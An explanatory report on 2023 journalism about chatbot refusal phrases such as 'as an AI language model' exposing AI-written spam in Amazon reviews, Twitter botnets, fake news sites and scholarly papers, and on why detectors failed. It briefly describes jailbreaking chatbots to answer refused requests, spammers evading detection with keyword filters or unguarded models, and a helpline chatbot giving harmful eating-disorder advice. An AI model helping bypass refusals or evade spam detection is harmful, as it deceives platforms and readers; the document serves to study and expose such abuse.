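# Chloe Xiang, Motherboard and the phrase "as an AI language model": reporting on AI-generated spam from 2023

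## What Chloe Xiang reported in 2023, and who wrote the story about the phrase

In April 2023 Motherboard, the technology desk of the media company VICE, reported that text written by chatbots was appearing in Amazon reviews and on Twitter. Careless spammers gave themselves away by leaving in the stock phrase "as an AI language model". Matthew Gault wrote the story, though people often link the subject to his colleague Chloe Xiang, who covered artificial intelligence (AI) for Motherboard that year. Xiang reported on related subjects, mostly fake images and fake news, and on chatbots that gave bad answers.

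A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in this basic procedure checks whether the resulting sentence is true. Because the choice involves chance, the same question can also get different answers. "We can never be absolutely certain what it's going to say next," Chinmay Hegde, an engineering professor at New York University, said in NYU's *Microsoft's Bing chatbot is also offering bad results*, after early tests of new products from Google and Microsoft had turned up errors.

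In this report, a chatbot is a large language model set up to answer people in conversation. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI introduced on 30 November 2022. Ji recalls in *Demystify ChatGPT* that social media was soon full of talk about it, with some users in awe of its long, coherent paragraphs and others afraid that it would take people's jobs. Motherboard published its story about the phrase less than five months after the release, when most people had little experience with chatbot prose.

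OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to decline certain requests and state its own limits, which it did in much the same words each time. When Motherboard's reporter asked for a dark joke, ChatGPT replied, "As an AI language model, I cannot generate inappropriate or offensive content." Another common opening is "I'm sorry, I cannot generate", which *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) recommends as a search term for finding more machine-run accounts. These refusal messages arrive as ordinary text in place of the requested joke or product review. Anyone reading the screen can see that the request has failed, but a script that copies the chatbot's output straight into a post will publish the refusal along with everything else. The leftover phrase then becomes a tell, a feature that reveals the text's origin.

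Motherboard's reporters covered more than gadgets. Lauren Kaori Gurley covered labour there, according to The New York Review's *Lauren Kaori Gurley* page, and some of Xiang's AI coverage also dealt with work. In the spring of 2023 she wrote about striking television writers, start-ups that used OpenAI's GPT-4 model to spend less on human programmers, and the secrecy around that model. When the heads of AI companies warned in May of a "risk of extinction", her story led with a critic who thought the warning diverted public attention from what mattered to what suited the companies' business. That August, four Motherboard journalists left to found 404 Media, a technology news site that Gault has since written for.

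### The authorship of the story

VICE's online copy of *AI Spam Is Already Flooding the Internet and It Has an Obvious Tell* has neither a byline nor a date. The article can be dated to April because it quotes an Amazon review posted on 13 April and describes a Twitter spam network that a researcher had uncovered "earlier this month". The attribution to Gault is less certain, since it comes from a news aggregator's listing rather than a byline.

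It fits what else is known. 404 Media's *Matthew Gault* page lists Motherboard among his former employers, and he was writing about AI there at the right time. VICE's dated list of Xiang's work shows that the two shared a byline on 1 June 2023, on a story about an Air Force official who took back a claim that an AI drone had killed its operator in a simulated test. People may have confused them simply because they worked on the same desk, covered overlapping subjects and wrote at least one article together.

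The missing byline is weak evidence either way. VICE's copy of Xiang's main article on AI fakes also lacks one, but VICE's *Chloe Xiang* author page confirms that she wrote it. The page listed that article at the top around the end of March 2023.

No known article by Xiang covers the phrase. VICE's lists of her work from about March, and from May to early July, include many stories on chatbots but none on this. The lists skip April, when the story about the phrase ran, so she could have written a companion piece, though there is no evidence of one. Judging by the headlines, her closest story to the subject of refusal messages was a March piece on "jailbreaking", which means wording a request so that a chatbot answers what it would otherwise refuse. The amateurs who did this presented it as a defence against a future in which companies decide their models' values in secret.

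### Disasters that never happened

Xiang's fullest treatment of AI-generated material was about images. VICE's *People Are Creating Records of Fake Historical Events Using AI*, published on 27 March 2023, describes a trend on the Midjourney Reddit forum for posting slideshows of invented disasters. Midjourney is a program that turns written descriptions into images. The disasters included a "Blue Plague" in the Soviet Union of the 1970s, a magnitude 9.1 earthquake and tsunami on the west coast of North America in 2001, and a solar storm that blacked out the United States in July 2012. Each slideshow showed the event from several viewpoints, then its aftermath, including press conferences and the clean-up.

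Much of the effect came from how Arctic_Chilean, the user behind the solar storm, presented the images, in chronological order and with captions like a photo agency's. In one, a grave Barack Obama addresses the nation on the evening of 17 July while the country prepares to protect its power grid. In another, green auroras hang over the Palace of Westminster, with a caption comparing them to those of the Carrington Event, a real solar storm in 1859. The premise drew on a real event of 23 July 2012, when the sun threw off an enormous cloud of charged matter, by some estimates as strong as the one in 1859. Arctic_Chilean imagined that it had come a few days earlier and struck the Earth a glancing blow. The user explained all of this in the comments and called the result a "what-if".

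Midjourney was by then on its fifth version. Earlier versions had produced hands with weirdly morphed fingers, which made fakes easy to spot, but Xiang judged that the new one had nearly perfected the human hand. It could also imitate the photographic style of a period, and Arctic_Chilean thought it had captured the look of early-2010s news footage very well. It could not show a city without power, although the slideshow was about a blackout. Shortly before, Xiang had covered a website that hoped to replace fashion models with AI, and the summary line of that story describes AI-generated images as "very stiff and easy-to-spot". The software may have been different, so the two stories don't measure progress, but the contrast gives some idea of how quickly a reporter on this beat had to revise a general statement.

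The article's one real dispute is over a different set of pictures, four grainy images of a crew filming a fake moon landing, which a user named Jordan Rhone had posted under the title "Staging the Moon Landing, 1969". Commenters immediately objected that Midjourney was going to feed conspiracy theories. Rhone replied that mocking the conspiracy theorists was essentially the goal, and explained the reasoning more fully to Motherboard. Rhone argued that a conspiracy theory does well as long as like-minded people only talk about it and imagine the proof for themselves. Once they are shown the scene they wanted to see, it falls short of what they had imagined, and they become desensitised to their own theory. Rhone also argued that everyone else learns to question such images and becomes less likely to believe what they see.

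Xiang called this "a good sentiment" but said people were already falling for AI-generated images. She gave two examples. One was a picture of the pope in a stylish white puffer coat, which appeared on Reddit on a Friday and spread to Twitter over the weekend, where many users took it for a photograph. One of them was the model Chrissy Teigen, who told her nearly 13 million followers that she had not given the coat a second thought. The other was a set of images of Donald Trump being arrested, which had not happened. Eliot Higgins, co-founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, tweeted them without an explicit label, and a lot of people believed them.

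These cases are evidence against the second half of Rhone's argument more than the first. Teigen had no theory about the pope to defend and was not on guard. If a healthy suspicion of images was going to spread through society, it had not spread far by March 2023. Neither Rhone nor Xiang had evidence about whether people who believe the moon landing was staged lose interest when they see one staged. They also did not discuss a drawback of the outcome Rhone hoped for: a public that has learned to doubt every striking picture will doubt the genuine ones too.

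Readers of a forum devoted to Midjourney know where its pictures come from. When a picture like the one of the pope's coat is reposted on Twitter, that context is lost, even if nobody who shares it lies. Xiang gave this as her main reason for expecting people to keep falling for such images, "especially as they are shared without context".

Xiang was guarded about remedies. A close look still exposed most fakes. Higgins pointed out that in the arrest pictures Trump wears a police utility belt and that faces and hands are distorted. TikTok had just announced that users must label realistic manipulated scenes and could not use deepfakes of public figures for political or commercial endorsements. Twitter already prohibited synthetic media that might deceive people and lead to harm. Sam Gregory, who ran the human rights organisation Witness, wanted rules that would address deception and still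 allow parody and advocacy. Xiang concluded that AI was developing so quickly that creating and maintaining adequate safeguards would be challenging.

Her examples support that fairly well. Distorted hands are a useful sign of a fake only until the next version of the software, and Midjourney's fifth version had already mostly fixed them. A labelling rule works if the person posting is honest or if the platform can recognise a fake without being told. Higgins, who debunks false images professionally, had not clearly labelled his own.

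### Fake news, a hoax and a court order

In May Xiang covered a man in China who, according to police, was trying to fool people, unlike the hobbyists on Reddit. VICE's *Chloe Xiang* page from the end of that month lists her story about his arrest for allegedly using ChatGPT to create fake news, in what appeared to be the country's first arrest over the misuse of AI. The fake news described a train crash that had never happened. More than 20 accounts posted it, and it drew over 15,000 clicks.

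Those are small numbers for an online rumour, and the case is weak evidence that ChatGPT made the deception possible, because anybody can write a few false paragraphs about a train crash. A chatbot saves labour, which matters when one person has 20 accounts to fill, but the story spread through the accounts. The arrest is better evidence that the Chinese authorities took the matter seriously.

Her next story on fakes focused on how they were distributed. On 22 May an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon went viral, and Xiang attributed its spread to Twitter accounts with blue check marks. The mark had once meant that Twitter had confirmed the account holder's identity. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, it began to sell the mark to subscribers and give their posts more prominence. A hoaxer could pay a monthly fee for a wider audience and a badge that many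 readers still took as a sign of reliability. These advantages did not depend on advances in image generation, and the same accounts could have spread an old photograph with a false caption just as well.

Xiang also wrote two reports on machine-generated text that did harm without anyone intending to deceive. On 30 May she reported that an eating disorder helpline, which had dismissed its human staff after they unionised, had switched off their automated replacement, Tessa, because of "harmful" responses. One person who had tried Tessa said that everything it suggested had contributed to their own eating disorder. On 1 June she covered an order by Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, responding to chatbots' tendency to make things up. The headline described the order as a ban on AI-generated court filings, but it only required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative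 AI to draft a filing or that a human had checked whatever it wrote.

That order is the only safeguard in these stories with an obvious means of enforcement. Lawyers sign what they file, so a judge who finds an invented precedent knows whom to punish. Twitter and Amazon had no comparable way to punish someone with a batch of disposable accounts.

Xiang's articles support the fairly modest position that realistic fakes were arriving faster than the safeguards against them, and that the design of the platforms helped them spread faster. She stated the first part outright in March. The second comes more from what she chose to report, above all in the Pentagon story. She also criticized platforms for other reasons. A piece of 6 July argued that regulators should have broken up Facebook years earlier, because users of its new service, Threads, could not delete it without also deleting Instagram.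 She did not treat online deception as a product of AI. A story of 14 June followed a website that had advertised fake hormone pills to transgender people and then disappeared, at a time when such sites were using social media to find customers. It would be a stretch to draw a general theory of what machine-written text does to the web from these articles.

Xiang has since worked as a social media manager at *The New Yorker* and founded *Keke Magazine*, where she is editor-in-chief, according to Harvard Review's *Chloe Xiang* page.

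## February to July 2023: how a leftover phrase exposed chatbot spam on Amazon and Twitter

Before reporters began searching for a leftover phrase, editors and forum moderators were picking out chatbot prose by eye. *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that pays its writers, stopped accepting stories on 20 February 2023. A few days earlier its editor, Neil Clarke (2023), had reported in *A Concerning Trend* that 38% of that month's submissions were spam. When submissions closed, he had 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones (42% of the total), according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023).

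The moderators of r/AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer history questions, also dealt with chatbot spam that month. A botnet, a group of accounts run by software under common control, fed the forum's questions to ChatGPT and posted the answers. VICE's *Reddit Moderators Brace for a ChatGPT Spam Apocalypse* reported that the moderators were banning 75 accounts a day at the height of the attack. Sarah Gilbert, one of the moderators, had found earlier chatbot answers "pretty easy to spot" because they were shallow and often false, but the botnet's answers were difficult to handle because they came in so fast.

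These judgements took experience, and outsiders could not check them. Clarke refused to describe the patterns he had noticed, partly because spammers would learn from them. He also feared that people could use some of them, such as regional trends, against honest authors. Finding the phrase "as an AI language model" took no such experience, because anyone could search for it and read the results.

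### How the phrase gets out

A spammer who wants a hundred product reviews can write one request with a gap for the product's name. A short script can then fill the gap, send the request to the chatbot and post the reply, or the spammer can do this by hand with copy and paste. ChatGPT sometimes began by saying it was happy to help, and sometimes it refused or listed what it could not do. Unless somebody reads the reply first, all of it goes online.

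A plain text search finds such posts only if the wording repeats. OpenAI's training narrowed the range of wordings its models used to refuse requests, even though the models pick their words partly by chance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they preferred more likely. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI's account of the model it released that March, describes an additional step for refusals. A copy of GPT-4 compared each answer with a written rubric and classified it, for example as "a refusal in the desired style", an evasive or rambling refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. The model being trained received a reward for refusing harmful requests. Such a reward does not dictate particular words, but it favours a formula that has scored well before, whatever the request was about.

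The wording of refusals still varied. OpenAI's report includes three complete refusals from different versions of GPT-4 in its discussion of risks, and only one contains the exact phrase. Another begins "My apologies, but I cannot provide", and the third begins "As an AI model developed by OpenAI". A search for "as an AI language model" would miss both, even if a spammer had posted them without checking.

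When a reporter asked ChatGPT about the phrase for Business Insider's *AI chatbots like ChatGPT appear to be leaving product reviews on Amazon* (2023), it replied that it was "programmed to introduce myself" in this way. The reply is poor evidence of why ChatGPT uses the phrase, because a chatbot has no record of its training to look up.

### The reviews on Amazon

VICE's *AI Spam Is Already Flooding the Internet*, an April article attributed to Matthew Gault, started with a search of Amazon. Its clearest example was a review of a waist trimmer, posted on 13 April, which opened, "Yes, as an AI language model, I can definitely write a positive product review". The reviewer had evidently asked a chatbot for praise and pasted in the whole reply. A second review criticised "precision rings", foam bands for people who play shooting games with a controller. The text disclaimed any personal experience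 of products and offered a negative review based on information available online. The account behind it had posted five reviews that day.

The third example differed because the reviewer made the source clear. In a review of the book *Whore Wisdom Holy Harlot*, they wrote, "I asked AI for a review of my book", added that they disagreed with parts of the result, and included ChatGPT's statement that it could not give opinions on books. A count of search results would still group this example with the waist trimmer.

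Amazon told Motherboard that it had "zero tolerance" for fake reviews, that it banned and sued offenders, and that it had teams tracking down the brokers who sell such reviews. It told Business Insider that machine-learning models looked for suspicious patterns before a review was published, and that more than 99% of the products customers viewed had only authentic reviews. The waist trimmer review casts doubt on the claim about screening, since even a simple keyword filter would have stopped it. The 99% figure is hard to assess because it counts products rather than reviews and depends on Amazon's ability to recognise a fake. The reporters' examples do not contradict it, because they do not show what share of Amazon's reviews was fake.

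Other outlets reported much the same finding in late April. CNBC found the phrase in reviews of products including car batteries, baby car seat mirrors and children's textbooks, according to Gizmodo's *AI-Generated Amazon Reviews Are Beginning to Spread*. One reviewer of maternity shorts wrote, "I don't have a body", then discussed the fabric and fit for six paragraphs. The Verge's article of 25 April grew out of a tweet posted four days earlier by @d_feldman, who had searched Amazon for the phrase, according to Know Your Meme's *As an AI Language Model*. The reports add less to one another than their number suggests because they relied on the same search of Amazon. Motherboard and CNBC both found examples involving waist trimmers and controller accessories.

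Business Insider added that some of the reviewers belonged to Amazon Vine, an invitation-only programme whose members receive free products in exchange for honest reviews. These reviewers probably had the product but could not be bothered to write about it. The leftover phrase is strong evidence that a chatbot wrote a review, but it does not show whether the reviewer used the product. An Amazon spokesperson later drew the same distinction in ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, saying the company would allow AI-assisted reviews that reflected a customer's genuine experience.

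### The Twitter network and Menczer's argument

For the Twitter spam, Gault relied on a pseudonymous researcher, Conspirador Norteño, who had found a spam network through a different refusal message: "I'm sorry, I cannot generate inappropriate or offensive content." Norteño counted at least 59,645 accounts, most of them created between 2010 and 2016. Some had a few old tweets on unrelated subjects, then years of silence, then spam, which suggested to Norteño that someone had hijacked or bought them. Motherboard found several more similar accounts, which tweeted about cryptocurrency and politics in Southeast Asia and posted the refusal message. Twitter had recently suspended them.

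The figure of 59,645 accounts in the network comes from Norteño's own tweets. Motherboard's check of several accounts supports the description of them, but it was too small to confirm the total. Even if the count is right, it gives little indication of how much of the accounts' output ChatGPT wrote.

Gault asked Filippo Menczer, who directs the Observatory on Social Media at Indiana University, about the wider question. Menczer thought that the visible slips were probably "a very tiny tip of the iceberg". He compared them to ordinary social media bots, which few people had known to be so numerous until his laboratory built tools to detect them almost ten years earlier. The comparison is a good reason to treat the visible cases as a minimum, but it does not show how many were hidden, and "very tiny" was a guess.

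Menczer worried more that chatbots had made it easy to write credible falsehoods, which social media already made easy to spread. A foreign government could, for instance, more easily run a campaign against vaccination. Menczer saw little hope in the usual remedies. Human moderation does not scale, and platforms were firing moderators. People are bad at recognising machine-written text, so teaching them to be careful would not help much, and developers can train AI systems to evade AI detectors. The remaining option was to regulate how content spreads. Someone might have to show that a post was real, harmless or from a vetted source before it could reach more than a certain number of people.

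This proposal is attractive because nobody has to work out who or what wrote a post. It would suit a case like the fake Pentagon explosion that Xiang covered in May, where a single image reached a huge audience. It does much less about the spam in Gault's article, because a review of a waist trimmer never reaches a large audience, and a network of thousands of accounts with few followers each could stay under any reasonable limit. In August 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised a ban on fake reviews that explicitly covers AI-generated ones, as Fortune (2024) reported. The ban applies regardless of how many people see a review.

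### How many of the accounts were bots?

For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, first released in July 2023, Menczer and his colleague Kai-Cheng Yang then searched Twitter for "as an ai language model". They credit the idea to two Twitter users, one of them Norteño. The search covered almost seven months ending on 23 April and returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people posting or retweeting ChatGPT's output and that the other 24 were probably bots.

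So about three in four of the accounts were false positives for spam. The phrase had been a joke since at least 22 February, when Elon Musk reposted a cartoon of a monster in a smiling mask with the disclaimer as its caption. Gault knew about the jokes and about openly automated bots such as @ReplyGPT, but he still argued that ChatGPT's error phrases were so common online that one could reasonably infer it was used extensively for spam. That inference was weak on Twitter, at least, because most of the accounts using the phrase were probably just talking about ChatGPT.

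Applying the 24% rate to all 9,112 accounts gives about 2,190 likely bots. But the sample had only 100 accounts, so the standard error is the square root of 0.24 × 0.76 / 100, or about 4.3 percentage points. This gives a 95% range of roughly 16% to 32%, or between about 1,400 and 2,950 accounts. The calculation assumes that the sample was random and that the two researchers judged each account correctly, but they say that definite identification is difficult.

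A second clue made Yang and Menczer more confident about some of the accounts. During the hand check, they noticed that many suspicious accounts linked to the same three websites, all posing as news outlets. Someone had registered the three domains within two days in February 2023 and hidden the owner's identity. The sites shared an IP address, took their articles from real publishers and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the sites and named them the "fox8" botnet after one of the sites.

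The accounts behaved as if one operator ran them. Each followed about 13 others in the group, with little variation, whereas follower counts among ordinary users vary enormously. They posted stolen selfies and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. The chance that any given fox8 account had replied to any other was 0.2%, against 0.016% among the remaining accounts that had used the phrase. The fox8 accounts also linked to the same three obscure websites, which people who merely found the disclaimer funny would have no reason to do.

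Yang and Menczer counted 7,972 accounts that used the phrase but did not belong to fox8. Adding fox8's 1,140 accounts gives exactly 9,112, so the botnet accounts for about half of the estimated 2,190 bots. Every fox8 account in the study had therefore posted the phrase at least once, and any account with the same operator that had never posted it would be missing. The researchers found 1,205 self-revealing tweets among the bots' recent posts, barely more than one per account, although the accounts had posted about 150 tweets each on average. With slips that rare, a good number of similar accounts would probably have made none.

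The slips show what the operator was asking for. Of the 1,205 tweets, 81% came from requests for harmful or hateful material and 4% from other forbidden requests, such as for investment advice. About 12% came from requests that ChatGPT could not carry out. In one, it said it could not browse Twitter and read specific tweets, presumably because the operator had asked it to reply to one. The 81% can't be taken as the share of the botnet's whole output that was harmful or hateful, because forbidden requests are much more likely than harmless ones to produce a refusal, as Yang and Menczer point out, and the harmless requests mostly left no trace.

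### Why the detectors did not help

Software that could recognise chatbot prose without relying on the phrase could find accounts that never posted it. Yang and Menczer first tried Botometer, a program from Menczer's laboratory that scores accounts from 0 to 5 by how bot-like they are. With a cut-off of 2.5, it missed nearly all of the fox8 accounts. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, and it relied mainly on features such as profiles and networks, which resembled those of real people in the fox8 accounts.

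They then tried two AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. GPTZero gives a probability and recommends a threshold of 0.65. It scored almost everything near zero, including the tweets in which ChatGPT identified itself. OpenAI's own detector scores text from 0 to 100 and labels it possibly AI-generated above 90. When the researchers joined all of an account's tweets together, most of the scores were close to zero. When they scored tweets one at a time, the self-revealing ones, which were recognisable without a detector, scored very high, but the rest were scattered over the whole range.

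Averaging the scores of an account's tweets looked more promising. The fox8 accounts averaged 57.7, against 48.6 for an equal number of human accounts. With a threshold of 52.7, the method reached an F1 score of 0.84 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of flagged accounts that are bots with the share of bots that get flagged. But the human scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 9.7 against 2.6 for the bots. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, the threshold catches about 97% of the bots and wrongly flags about a third of the humans. Those rates give an F1 score of 0.84, matching the published score.

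Flagging a third of humans is useless on Twitter, where Yang and Menczer believed that bots using language models were still rare, though it is tolerable in a test where half of the accounts are bots. They applied the threshold to 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, and it labelled 815 (41%) as bots. They then examined the 250 with the highest scores by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious, none of which they could definitely attribute to a language model. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and "Thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60.

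OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) warns that the company's detector is very unreliable on texts below 1,000 characters, and an ordinary tweet is far shorter than that. Even on OpenAI's own test texts, the detector caught only 26% of AI writing and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

### Spam without the phrase

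Jokes are the easier error to deal with because someone can read the tweet, look at the account and discard it, which is how Yang and Menczer found the 76. Edited spam never appears in the search results, so checking them can't reveal how much there is. Avoiding the search was also easy. Yang and Menczer noted that an operator could add a basic keyword filter or switch to a model without OpenAI's safeguards. Protos' *X users manipulated by ChatGPT bots to visit malicious crypto sites* quotes Wired's judgement that a correctly configured botnet of this kind "would be difficult to spot". According to Fortune, fraud researchers at the company DoubleVerify found fake app store reviews in 2024, some of which still contained "I am a language model" while others seemed authentic.

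Reddit's moderators faced both errors every day, missing AI-generated posts and suspecting human ones. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) draws on interviews with fifteen of them that summer. Twelve mentioned looking for particular words, phrases or forms, and several also pasted suspicious posts into AI-text detectors. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, a forum for short fiction, complained that one detector had flagged every poem. On r/explainlikeimfive, where users ask for simple explanations, a moderator preferred to watch a suspect for a while rather than risk banning someone who had not used ChatGPT. The title comes from a moderator of r/news, who was confident of removing the obvious cases but assumed there were many others.

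*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) offers some later evidence on whether question-and-answer forums filled up with machine-written replies that moderators had missed. It ran two newer detectors on 223,775 comments from 149 communities. Neither found that machine-written comments had grown faster in the communities people use for information than in the comparison group. One found a relative fall, which the other did not reproduce. This counts against the idea that places like r/AskHistorians suffered more than the rest of Reddit, but it doesn't show how much machine-written material there was in either group.

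## From May 2023: the phrase in news sites, product titles and papers, and why it became a weaker sign

Tweets containing refusal messages also led investigators to fake news sites. In April 2023 two analysts at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news outlets, noticed such tweets and began searching for the same wording elsewhere, according to The Washington Post's *AI bots are everywhere now* (2024). On 1 May *Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023) reported 49 sites in seven languages that appeared to be mostly or entirely machine-written.

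They had searched Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and a media monitoring service for phrases that chatbots often produce, such as "as an AI language model" and "my cutoff date in September 2021". One hit was not enough, so the analysts also looked for such phrases in a site's other articles and ran articles through GPTZero, the detector that failed on Yang and Menczer's tweets. All 49 sites had published at least one error message, which is expected because the analysts found the sites by searching for such messages.

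The messages show what some of the operators had asked for. CelebritiesDeaths.com announced that President Biden had died, then published the chatbot's objection that fabricating such news was unethical. BestBudgetUSA.com mostly rewrote CNN articles, and dozens of its pages contained phrases like "I am not capable of producing 1500 words", followed by an offer of a summary. Sadeghi and Arvanitis emailed the 29 sites that listed contact details, and only two confirmed using AI. Most of the others did not reply or had listed addresses that did not work, so the evidence that they used AI came from their published text.

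### From 49 sites to 3,006

NewsGuard had found 150 sites by the time it launched a public tracker, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard To Track AI-Generated Misinformation*. The count had reached 966 when The Decoder published *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages*. It was 3,006 in the 17 March 2026 update of *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues.

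A site must meet four conditions to appear on the tracker. There must be clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of its content, and strong evidence that the site publishes it without significant human oversight. Sadeghi and colleagues give error messages left in numerous articles as an example of the latter. An average reader must also be able to mistake the content for the work of human journalists, and the site must not clearly disclose that it uses AI.

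Five days before that update, NewsGuard (2026) announced a system that no longer relies on the error messages. A Pangram Labs detector flags sites with a lot of machine-written text, and analysts review the results and remove false positives. The announcement lists three of the four conditions but omits the lack of human oversight, which leftover phrases had helped to prove.

This makes the growth figures harder to interpret. According to NewsGuard, the total more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Even the lower rate would add 3,600 sites in a year, more than the entire list, so growth that fast must be recent. Some of the acceleration may come from better searching rather than more sites. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells its list to advertisers who want to avoid such sites. The advertising does exist, though, and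 NewsGuard had earlier found as many as 141 major brands advertising on such sites within two months.

NewsGuard's total is still more likely to be too low than too high. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reported in July on an investigator who had identified more than 15,000 sites in French alone. The two counts may use different definitions, but a gap that large suggests that NewsGuard had found only some of the sites.

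### Products named after a refusal

In January 2024, refusal messages appeared as product names on Amazon. The technology site Futurism found a listing for a brown chest of drawers whose title began, "I'm sorry but I cannot fulfill this request". Amazon removed the listings that Futurism and other sites had reported, but apparently did not search for others itself. The Washington Post found more that week by searching for similar messages.

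The wording suggests how the titles came about. A seller with thousands of products can keep them in a spreadsheet, one per row. A listing tool puts the details from each row into a fixed request for an attractive title, copies the chatbot's reply into the title field, and then uploads the whole batch. If a row is blank, the tool still sends the request, and the chatbot replies that it needs more details. This would explain a weightlifting accessory whose title included an apology for being "unable to analyze or generate a new product title without additional information". The chest of drawers is more puzzling. Its title cites OpenAI's usage policy, which doesn't prohibit furniture listings, so something else in the request must have set off the refusal.

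A title like this is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than the same words in a review. Amazon had no rule against using AI on product pages and required only that a title identify the product, which these titles did not do. The seller had been careless, but the chest of drawers may well have existed, and a customer who ordered it might have received what the photograph showed.

The posts on X, formerly Twitter, are harder to excuse. One verified account replied to a tweet about Hunter Biden by stating that the requested response would violate OpenAI's policy. The writer Parker Molloy posted a video of many verified accounts that had tweeted much the same thing. Musk had promoted paid verification as a way to combat bots, but some of the paying accounts were evidently bots or people using chatbots to reply for them. On the blogging platform Medium, a post of tips for content creators opened with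 a refusal to write promotional material with affiliate links, which pay the writer a commission on sales. OpenAI told The Washington Post that its policies prohibited using its models for false engagement, such as fake comments and reviews, and that it could act against the accounts responsible.

### Leftover phrases in scholarly papers

Several people are supposed to read a scientific paper before it is published, unlike an Amazon title. Yet Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, kept finding papers that contained "Regenerate response", the label of a button that early versions of ChatGPT displayed below each answer. The authors had apparently copied the label along with the text. Retraction Watch's *Signs of undeclared ChatGPT use in papers mounting* (2023) reported that by October 2023 he had flagged more than 30 such papers, not counting those in predatory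 journals. He wondered how the words had got past the coauthors, editors, referees and typesetters.

Simple searches gave larger but less reliable numbers. 404 Media's *Scientific Journals Are Publishing Papers With AI-Generated Text* found 115 results on Google Scholar for "As of my last knowledge update", which ChatGPT used when explaining how recent its information was. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Latest Crisis* (2024) pointed out that Google Scholar indexes almost anything that looks like a paper. In a more selective index, eight of ten results for another chatbot opening, "Certainly, here is", were papers about ChatGPT. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* also could not exclude studies of AI models from its phrase counts.

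Glynn's *Academ-AI* (2024) gives a more careful account, based on individual papers rather than a count of search results. Glynn searched Google Scholar for wording typical of chatbots and kept cases where the authors appeared not to have declared their use of AI. The analysis released in November 2024 covered 500 examples. An updated version covers 768 and reaches the same main conclusions, but the figures below come from the first 500.

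Only 43 papers, or 8.6% of the examples, contained text in which the chatbot called itself a language model. One was a medical case report about a four-month-old girl, with an apology for lacking "patient-specific data" in the middle of its summary. The button label appeared in 58 papers, and 13.8% of the examples contained text that addressed the reader as "you", as a chatbot addresses its user. A search for only the phrase in Motherboard's headline story would have missed more than nine in ten of the papers Glynn collected.

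Journals had corrected 15 of the 500 (3.0%). Six of these were full retractions, and in five the journal had changed the article without a formal notice. Formal corrections took a median of 104 days, so journals may have dealt with some of the newer papers since. The quality of the corrections is a bigger worry. Of the five that were not retractions, only one brought the article into line with the publisher's policy on declaring AI. In another, the journal added a declaration to the correction notice but left the chatbot's text in the article.

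A leftover button label does not harm a paper's argument, and according to one correction, the authors had used ChatGPT only to edit the English of some new material. But the label can give an editor a reason to look further. After "regenerate response" turned up in the reference list of a paper on blended learning in *PLOS ONE*, the editors checked the whole list and found that 18 of its 76 references did not seem to exist. Reviewers had missed all 18, and the list might never have been checked if the authors had removed the phrase.

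For *As of My Last Knowledge Update* (2025), Artur Strzelecki of the University of Economics in Katowice searched only journals in the top half of the Scopus database by citation score and found chatbot phrases in 89 papers, according to Science in Poland. That is a tiny number for a database of that size, and it mostly reflects how many authors didn't read their own manuscripts.

*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates the use of language models from words that became much more common after 2022 than earlier trends predicted. For 2025, the estimate is 54% of papers, give or take 8 points, while 0.81% declared such use. Almost every declaration mentioned grammar, clarity or language editing, so most of the undeclared use may be equally harmless, and it would be wrong to call these papers spam. But if language models can be used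 in half of a field's papers without most readers noticing, we can't learn much about total use by searching for refusal messages.

### Why the phrase catches less

Spammers can defeat a search for the phrase with a keyword filter, as Yang and Menczer noted, and a paper's author can find and remove it by reading the manuscript once. Glynn worried that once the phrase is well known, dishonest authors will spend a few minutes removing it rather than many hours checking the content, and the invented references will remain. Glynn still wanted journals to act on the cases they could detect, because a real risk of being caught might persuade other authors to declare their use of AI. That seems plausible for careless authors, but less so for those who already proofread.

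Chatbots have also changed. OpenAI replaced the "Regenerate response" label, so text newly copied from ChatGPT no longer includes those words, and a cutoff date of September 2021 fits only older models. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages needless reminders that the assistant is an AI language model as a waste of the reader's time. Models can still refuse requests, but direct refusals without stock phrases are harder to find by searching.

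Meanwhile, people kept quoting the phrase. Innocent uses already outnumbered spam on Twitter in 2023, and later jokes, news stories and papers about chatbots add to them. If spammers remove the phrase while others keep repeating it, spam makes up a smaller share of the results even if the total amount of spam grows.

All of this makes a decline likely but does not measure it. NewsGuard's and Glynn's totals are cumulative, so they would keep rising even if new cases became rare. To measure a decline, someone would have to run the same search on comparable samples of text each year and remove the quotations by hand.

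### Fragments and style

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have compiled a guide to signs of AI writing that includes newer kinds of traces left by chatbots. ChatGPT marks its sources with internal codes that its website turns into links, but these can come out as gibberish when someone pastes the text elsewhere. Web addresses copied from ChatGPT may end in a tag that identifies it as the source of the visit. The guide also lists references to books and articles that do not exist, and identification numbers that lead nowhere.

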